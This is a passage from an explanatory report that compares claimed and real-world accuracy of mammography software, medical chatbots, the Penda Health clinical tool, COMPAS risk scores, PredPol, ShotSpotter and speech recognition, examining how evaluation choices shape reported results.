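The MASAI trial also measured how well radiologists performed with the software when their decisions affected real patients. Computer-aided detection had failed at this stage, because marks that looked helpful on stored images led radiologists to recall more healthy women. Random assignment also addresses the main weakness of the studies by Fenton and Lehman, because it should have made the two groups alike in everything except the screening method. The software is therefore the most likely cause of any differences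 too large to be explained by chance.

According to the published abstract, public bodies and a cancer charity funded the research, which makes it more independent than a seller's own test. The results apply most directly to countries where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The workload in Sweden fell mostly because fewer mammograms needed a second reading, and clinics in the United States would not save that time because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there.

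## Medical chatbots tested alone and with the public

In the Swedish mammography trial, trained radiologists decided what to do with the software's findings. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually have no medical training, yet they have to choose what to tell it and whether to trust the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a large experiment in which three chatbots nearly always named a relevant illness when tested alone, but people using them usually did not.

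Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. A model's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right when given the whole case. The accuracy of a person with a model is the share of cases the person gets right after using it, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. Their combined lists were the reference standard.

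The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

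| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

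On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded in at most about 48% of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Participants overall chose the right level 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

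In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues conclude that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment." That fairly describes the results for naming conditions but overstates the results for choosing a level of care, where the chatbots made no measurable difference.

The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast between 94.9% and 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' lists, and wrong guesses were not penalized. This favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about level of care had a single right answer, and the models did much worse on it even when tested alone.

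### Where the right answers got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants. Relying on participants' descriptions instead of the full scenarios therefore lowered the rate by roughly 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

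Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 patients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 cases from just the referral letter and an interview. When researchers test a model on a finished case, somebody has already done the interview, so the score leaves out a large part of a doctor's job.

Two participants described the brain haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign, so the model had some reason to answer differently. But a doctor would have asked about it, and the other symptoms were alarming enough to warrant emergency care.

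Participants also had to choose between correct and incorrect suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than choosing from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

If participants named only conditions the chatbot had mentioned, then at most about half of those who saw a relevant condition put it in their answer. At that rate, even if every participant had described the case perfectly and the models had mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, the success rate would have been at most about 48%, roughly the same as the control group's. To beat a search engine, a chatbot would also have to make clear which of its suggestions the user should take seriously.

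### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. MedQA is a widely used benchmark of this kind, and Bean and colleagues picked 236 of its questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

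Simulated patients are meant to make testing more realistic. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

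Real people did only slightly better at choosing the level of care in scenarios that were easy for simulated patients, and no better at naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship could still exist. It is much clearer that the simulation overestimated how well people would do.

### Newer models and real symptoms

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether people using them would do better. A Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek with a search engine could help answer this question. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial had 6,360 participants and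 finished in July 2025. The researchers do not appear to have published results.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the feature's advice on how urgently people need care. The test involved no human users, so it cannot show whether people describe their symptoms well or follow the advice.

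Some evidence suggests that newer models do not necessarily make real conversations safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of health conversations rated high-risk rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. But people may have brought more serious problems to the newer models, so the increase does not prove that GPT-5.1 would give worse answers to the same questions.

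Another objection is that the Oxford participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms and may have tried less hard than someone in pain. A sick person can also answer questions that a script does not cover. But real patients may be frightened, and they have no written summary of their symptoms to consult. The control group faced the same artificial task, so the comparison between chatbots and search engines is more trustworthy than either group's percentage alone.

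In Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information, and were about 28% more accurate on average. This suggests that better design can recover some of the information people leave out.

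The correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five in 77.7% of the Fitbit cases that the researchers could check. This figure measures the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not of the conclusions users drew from it. It also covers only the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, fewer than one in ten of all participants.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE chatbot with 100 patients of a Boston clinic before their appointments. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than those in the Oxford study. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the clinic's doctors received the list before seeing each patient, so it may have influenced some of their diagnoses. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses similar in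 quality, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

A physician watched every AMIE conversation and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. None had to be stopped, which is encouraging, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study had no control group. Someone deciding alone whether to call an ambulance is in a very different position. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or judging urgency at this time. The Oxford results support that caution, though they also suggest that people who avoid chatbots are no better at judging urgency.

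### The Penda Health clinics in Kenya

Trained staff might make better use of a model than the public does. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers instead of doctors. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

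In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 doctors who rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in the AI group and 35% in the other group, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%, respectively.

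The improvement depended on persuading clinicians to use the advice. At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with one another, and the rate fell to 20%. Before the coaching, diagnostic errors were reduced by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, which could have been due to chance.

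OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) concludes, "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." The effect of coaching gives this some support, but doctors who rated the visits found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final diagnosis signal was green. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

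The doctors also rated the care from the notes alone, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can raise the ratings without improving the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

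The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the other patients. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

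The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. Clinicians in the control group may also have learned from the tool. Penda's earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so if the staff were largely the same, many of them had recently used the tool.

As in the first study, expert reviewers rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to feverish patients or at diagnosing high blood pressure, which makes it more plausible that part of the improvement was in the written records rather than in care. Individual patients may still have benefited. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed an infant's heart defect.

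Even trained users left much of the good advice unused. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so these figures may be closer to ordinary practice than those from the coached clinicians.

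Deaths and hospital admissions would be a more convincing measure than notes, but they are rare in primary care. There were 17 among the control patients analyzed and 14 in the AI group. Detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

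## Offender risk scores, crime prediction and gunshot alerts

Penda Health could phone its patients to ask whether they had recovered, but police and courts rarely have such a direct check on the software they use. Police records leave out burglaries that nobody reports, and officers who arrive at an empty street often cannot tell whether anyone fired a gun there. These gaps limit what can be learned about three American products. COMPAS, which scores a person's risk of reoffending, was about as accurate in outside tests as its developer reported. The evidence is harder to interpret for PredPol, which forecast where crimes would happen, and for ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones.

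### COMPAS and its reported accuracy

COMPAS uses a questionnaire and a person's criminal record to produce scores from 1 to 10 for several kinds of risk. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), labels scores of 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. Each score ranks the person against a comparison group, so a 10 means they are in the riskiest tenth of that group, not that they are almost certain to reoffend.

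In a guide for practitioners, Northpointe (2011) listed AUCs from seven studies in Michigan, New York and California, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 depending on the place and the outcome. Among 25,009 people in the Californian study, the AUC was 0.70 for any new arrest and 0.65 for violent offences. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, measured an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation, but COMPAS substantially overestimated the risk in certain traffic-law cases.

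In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new offences (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). They calculated concordance, which works like an AUC but also considers how soon people reoffended. It was 63.6% with the scores grouped into low, medium and high, and 66.4% with all ten levels. The developer's own study, *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009), had reported 68%. Part of that small gap comes from ProPublica's grouping of the scores, which discards information.

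The developer of COMPAS has come to describe similar results more favorably. In 2009 Northpointe cited a rule of thumb that an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70 suggests "low to moderate" accuracy. Its 2011 guide called 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate". *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that by 2019 the company, renamed equivant, was calling values above 0.64 "good". Buyers should therefore rely on the AUC itself rather than the developer's description of it.

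In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had no training in criminal justice. The participants, recruited online, read short descriptions of Broward defendants. Their pooled predictions were right for 67% of defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65%. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant welcomed this "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as further confirmation that COMPAS works. The study supports the reported figures, but it also suggests that a county could get similar accuracy without buying COMPAS.

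### Errors among Black and white defendants

ProPublica's main finding was about who bore the errors. It treated medium and high scores as predictions that a defendant would reoffend within two years. The percentages below follow from its published counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 | 7,214 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% | 45% |
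| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% | 65% |

ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted" reoffending 61% of the time. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of people predicted to reoffend who did. The overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 55% for predicting that nobody would reoffend.

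ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score on COMPAS, Northpointe's test. Northpointe disputed the analysis, as ProPublica reported, arguing that a given score meant much the same for both groups because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and counted how many COMPAS had wrongly flagged, while Northpointe started with the flagged people, as a judge would, and looked at how many reoffended.

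Alexandra Chouldechova showed why it is hard to satisfy both sides in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). The measures are tied together by this formula:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value × sensitivity

An imperfect test cannot have the same positive predictive value, sensitivity and false positive rate in two groups with different base rates. If COMPAS had achieved a positive predictive value of 61% and a sensitivity of 63% in both groups, its false positive rate at Broward's base rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That 16-percentage-point gap is most of the 21-point gap that ProPublica found. A developer could close it by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but the same score would then lead to different treatment depending on race.

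Northpointe's defence holds only if new arrests measure reoffending equally well for both groups. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the arrests counted as correct predictions reflect policing, and the 63% for Black defendants is too high. Court records cannot show how large that effect is.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders when it built its two-year sample (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). Barenstein's correction lowered the base rate from 45% to 36% but barely changed the false positive rates, so the finding about race still held. The positive predictive value is more sensitive to the base rate and would fall from 61% to about 52%, given the sensitivity and false positive rate in the table.

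Predictions of violent crime were right much less often. Of the 1,986 people with medium or high scores for violence, only 389 (20%) went on to commit a recorded violent offence. The score was still somewhat informative, since the rate among people with low scores was 8%. Concordance was 65.1%, about the same as for reoffending in general. There were so many false alarms mainly because only 11% of the whole group committed a violent offence.

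Hundreds of American jurisdictions still use COMPAS, according to a draft study by Severson. The study covers 40,170 stays in a New Mexico jail that uses COMPAS to assign security levels. The AUC for predicting misconduct there was 0.585. Using only three security levels probably lowered that figure, and misconduct in jail is a different outcome from reoffending after release. People classed as maximum security were 2.7 times as likely as those classed as minimum security to break a rule at some point, but they also stayed almost three times as long. Their rate of infractions per day, a more informative measure, was only 17% higher.

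Michigan, where Northpointe had tested COMPAS, planned to start trialing another prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but that their announcement did not explain how they calculated this.

### PredPol's crime forecasts

PredPol used police crime reports to mark boxes on a map, each about 500 feet (150 metres) wide, where it expected particular crimes during a shift. Its founders helped run the best-known trial of the method, reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015). The software's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as boxes chosen by a police analyst. In Los Angeles, the researchers also randomised which forecast officers received each day. Patrols that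 followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analyst's forecasts had no significant effect.

The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2023, The Markup's news article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* examined 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift, a success rate below half a percent.

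The journalists counted only boxes that no officer had visited. Geolitica claimed that patrols prevent crime, so if no crime occurred during a shift in a patrolled box, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol worked. Of the 38 police departments The Markup had investigated, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records to distinguish between these explanations. Officers there had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, so patrols barely affected the test of the forecasts. The department said even those visits were coincidences because it never used the software to direct patrols.

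The success rate of below half a percent is less damning than it sounds, because the number of predictions guaranteed a low rate. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with only 336 relevant crimes in almost ten months. For robbery and aggravated assault, there were 5,722 unpatrolled predictions and 139 crimes, so the success rate would have been only 2.4% even if each crime had fallen inside exactly one box.

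A fairer test compares the share of crimes inside the boxes with the share of the city that the boxes covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles. The Markup generously enlarged the boxes to 600 feet on each side, so each covered about 0.2% of the city for a little under half a day.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
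| Reported crimes inside a matching box | 20 of 139 (14%) | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| Share of the city's area and hours inside boxes | about 2% | about 3.4% |

Boxes placed at random would have contained about three of the robberies and assaults, so Geolitica's software did roughly seven times better than chance. For burglary, its boxes contained eight crimes when about four would be expected by chance, a difference that could be luck. The Markup's comment that Geolitica did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is reasonable for burglary but too harsh for the robbery and assault forecasts.

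Doing better than random guesses is easy, however, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which 4.5% of blocks accounted for half of all reported crime over 14 years. If Plainfield were similar, boxes covering 2% of the city, chosen at random from its worst blocks, would contain about 22% of the crime, more than the software's 14%. This comparison favors the blocks because researchers identified them afterwards and counted every type of crime. Still, a map of past crime would quite possibly have done as well as the software. A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

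Checking whether the software outperformed an analyst in Plainfield would require forecasts from an analyst who chose the same number of boxes for the same shifts, which The Markup did not have. Its result is compatible with the 2015 trial, since software can predict twice as many crimes as an analyst and still be wrong more than 99% of the time. Both results also have weaknesses, because people with a stake in the product ran the trial and The Markup could match predictions only to reported crimes. By one official estimate, only 41% of victims of violent crime go to the police. If unreported crimes happened in the same places as reported ones, the true success rate for robbery and assault would be more than twice as high, but still below 2%.

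With so many predictions, a few striking successes are inevitable. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that he did not know of the incident and doubted the department had used the software much, "if at all".

### When patrols change the crime figures

If Plainfield had acted on the forecasts, the test would have been much harder to interpret, because patrols affect both how much crime happens and how much is recorded. For example, two streets might each have 100 offences, of which residents report 40. If police send patrols to the first street and notice 20 offences there that nobody would have reported, the records will show 60 crimes on that street and 40 on the other. Software trained on those records will send more patrols to the first street, and its forecasts will look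 increasingly accurate even though the two streets are equally dangerous.

Patrols can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. If they deter 20 of the 100 offences, residents report only 32 of the remaining 80, and officers detect no others, the predicted trouble spot appears safer than its neighbour. Both effects can occur together, and researchers cannot separate them using crime reports alone. Randomly choosing which predicted places to patrol would help separate them, especially if researchers also surveyed residents about crimes they had not reported.

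Risk scores can also affect the data used to measure their accuracy. When a judge keeps someone in jail because of a high COMPAS score, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Accuracy studies have to rely on people who were free long enough to be arrested again, so their highest-risk group is missing some of the people judges thought most dangerous.

Geolitica planned to shut down at the end of 2023, according to a Wired report cited by The Markup. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code, so PredPol's forecasting model appears to be out of use.

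### How ShotSpotter reached 97%

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud bangs, and software filters out those that are clearly not gunfire and locates the rest. An employee then listens to the recording and looks at the sound wave before deciding whether to alert the police. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds.

ShotSpotter has advertised 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and said these figures came "directly from police department reporting". The company counts an alert as an error only if a customer reports it as one and ShotSpotter's own staff agree. If officers find nothing and the department does not report an error, the alert counts as correct.

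This rule counts an alert as correct unless police report it as false, so the accuracy figure depends on how many false alerts they report. Suppose ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts and 200 are false. If police report all 200, the reported accuracy is 80%. If they report 20, it is 98%, and if they report none, it is 100%. Officers have little reason to report most doubtful cases, because finding an empty street does not prove that the noise was a firework.

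ShotSpotter paid a consultancy to check its accuracy figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) confirmed an accuracy of 97.69% across 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021, with false alerts making up 0.36%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) used the same method and found 97.63% for 2022. The consultants checked the company's arithmetic against its own records but did not listen to recordings or investigate whether anyone had fired a gun.

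Edgeworth recognised that silent customers could inflate the result, so it removed the tenth of customers who reported the fewest potential errors, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this test compares customers only with one another. If every police department reported one false alert in ten, removing the quietest would change almost nothing, and the figure would still be far too high. In each year of Edgeworth's main comparison, accuracy fell as it excluded more of the quiet customers. In 2019, it fell from 97.39% to 96.65%. These drops are small, but they are consistent with silence raising the score.

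ShotSpotter also mislabels the 0.5% as a false positive rate. The figure is the share of alerts that turn out to be false, so it amounts to a claim that 99.5% of alerts are real gunfire. A false positive rate is the share of fireworks, backfires and other bangs that lead to an alert.

### What police found at the scene

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases. For the other 45,620, or 91%, they recorded no victim, witness, gun or fired casing, according to Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022). About 8,300 of these had no recorded outcome, so critics, who often quote the figure as though 91% of the alerts were false, are treating missing information as failure, just as the company treats it as success. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, 11% led to evidence of a gun crime. A study by the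 MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, also found no gun crime after 89% of Chicago alerts, according to a University of Michigan (2026) policy brief.

New York's figures are more useful because police there separate alerts they cannot confirm from alerts they judge to be false. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the results for 940 alerts in June 2023:

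| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

ShotSpotter's accuracy in June was somewhere between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. Even the upper figure is below the company's claim of 99.5%. Police ruled out gunfire for 5% of the alerts, ten times the advertised rate of false alerts. These figures cover only one month in one city, but the share of alerts confirmed as shootings was also low in the other months the auditors checked, between 8% and 20%.

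The company's chief executive replied that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence." SoundThinking (2024) pointed out that revolvers do not eject casings, that gunmen may pick theirs up, and that witnesses and even victims often refuse to help the police. It also supplied recordings of unconfirmed incidents and said that anyone could hear gunshots in them. These are good reasons not to count the 771 unconfirmed alerts as errors, but they do not justify counting them as successes. Because the company selected the recordings, they cannot show how many of the 771 were real.

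Another part of the defence is that most gunfire never leads to an emergency call. SoundThinking puts the unreported share in New York at 75–80%, and Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution estimate of 88%. However, the Brookings estimate uses ShotSpotter's own data. When alerts are compared with emergency calls, a false alert looks the same as a real gunshot that nobody reported, so false alerts would inflate the estimated share of unreported gunfire.

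SoundThinking's letter also says that its New York contract requires "a 90% accuracy rate". The contract uses this formula:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings dismissed as other noise)

False alerts raise this score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed five, for a score of 78%. If it had also sent 200 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 91% and met the 90% target. The formula was meant to discourage missed shootings, and falling short of the target in Manhattan counted against the company. But the city left out a second measure, which it would need to account for false alerts.

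New York police say the number of confirmed shootings is the wrong test because alerts help officers reach victims sooner. The comptroller found that officers responded to alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, 1 minute 38 seconds faster than to emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. But officers also spent about 427 hours in June 2023 investigating alerts that they either could not confirm or judged to be false. The University of Michigan brief reports no meaningful effect on response times in Detroit.

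Cities are still divided over gunshot detection. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026) reports that Phoenix renewed its $6 million contract in December despite limited evidence that the technology is effective. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and has since been revising its plans for a gunshot detection trial, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. A trial could avoid much of the argument over unconfirmed alerts if police fired guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, then checked which ones produced an alert.

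## Speech recognition and AI medical scribes

People who listen to recorded speech can usually agree on the words, so speech recognition has a standard accuracy measure. Since 2016, developers have used it to claim that their software transcribes conversations as well as people do. Outside researchers measured much higher error rates on customer service calls and among Black speakers. Doctors now use software that also drafts a note of the whole visit. Testers have to decide which faults in these notes count as errors, and that decision can change the result more than the choice of product does.

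### Word error rate

A person first transcribes the recording, and testers treat that transcript as correct. They then count the words that the software got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a nurse says, "She is not allergic to penicillin," and the software writes, "She is now allergic to penicillin." One substitution in six words gives an error rate of 17%, and the meaning is reversed. If the software had written, "She is not allergic to the penicillins," one substitution and one insertion would give an error rate of 33%, but no doctor would be misled.

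In a 2022 magazine column, *Is AI at human parity yet?*, Beaver points out that word error rate counts every word equally. A system with a 1% error rate can still fail its users if it gets the important words wrong, and a system with a 15% error rate can serve them well. The rate can also exceed 100%, because words the system adds count as errors.

### The claims of human parity

Microsoft made the first widely publicised claim to match human transcribers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) tested the company's system on two sets of recorded American phone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

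To measure human accuracy, Microsoft included the same recordings in the weekly batch it sent to a commercial transcription firm. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. Neither knew it was a test. The researchers described this as a measure of ordinary professional work, and it was a fair one.

People do better when they take more care, however. The Microsoft paper cites earlier work on a similar test, in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. A developer could therefore claim parity at quite different error rates, depending on how carefully the people worked. IBM replied the next year in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), with more accurate transcribers and a slightly better system of its own:

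| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| A transcriber in IBM's study | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's human transcribers listened to the recordings more times than Microsoft's and could hear the conversation around each utterance, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017). Neither company's system matched the accuracy of IBM's transcribers, and on CallHome, which consists of conversations between friends and relatives, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than the human transcriber. IBM attributed this gap to distribution shift, since nearly all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard.

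Microsoft reduced its Switchboard error rate to 5.1% later in 2017, matching IBM's figure for human error, and Google announced 4.9% on a benchmark it did not name. Beaver adds in Microsoft's defence that the company's speech group acknowledged that matching human accuracy on one benchmark did not mean matching it everywhere.

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that people also wrote the transcripts used as the correct answers. Conversational speech has no other ground truth. When two error rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, mistakes in those transcripts could determine which one is lower.

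### Commercial products on real calls

In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three leading commercial speech recognition products on 50 real customer service calls. They also tested the products on the Switchboard and CallHome benchmarks, for which the best published error rates were by then 5% and 9%.

| | Switchboard | CallHome | Service calls |
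|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Product 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Product 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The products made about twice as many errors on the benchmarks as the best research systems. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers usually cut the test recordings into separate utterances, whereas the products received five-minute stretches and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also learn which words are likely to follow one another from conversations similar to those in the test, while a commercial product has to handle any subject.

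The three products averaged an error rate of 11% on Switchboard and 18% on service calls. Nearly half of the gap between the published 5% and the 18% on service calls was therefore present even on the Switchboard recordings. The rest probably reflects harder conversations. Error rates were highest on travel bookings, at 21% to 22%, perhaps because callers mention more dates, prices and place names, which are also the words a booking depends on.

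The calls contained only 2.2 hours of speech, and most of the researchers worked for Avaya, which sells call-centre technology. For legal reasons they could not name the products or release the recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test on service calls, though their benchmark results are easier to check.

### Higher error rates for Black speakers

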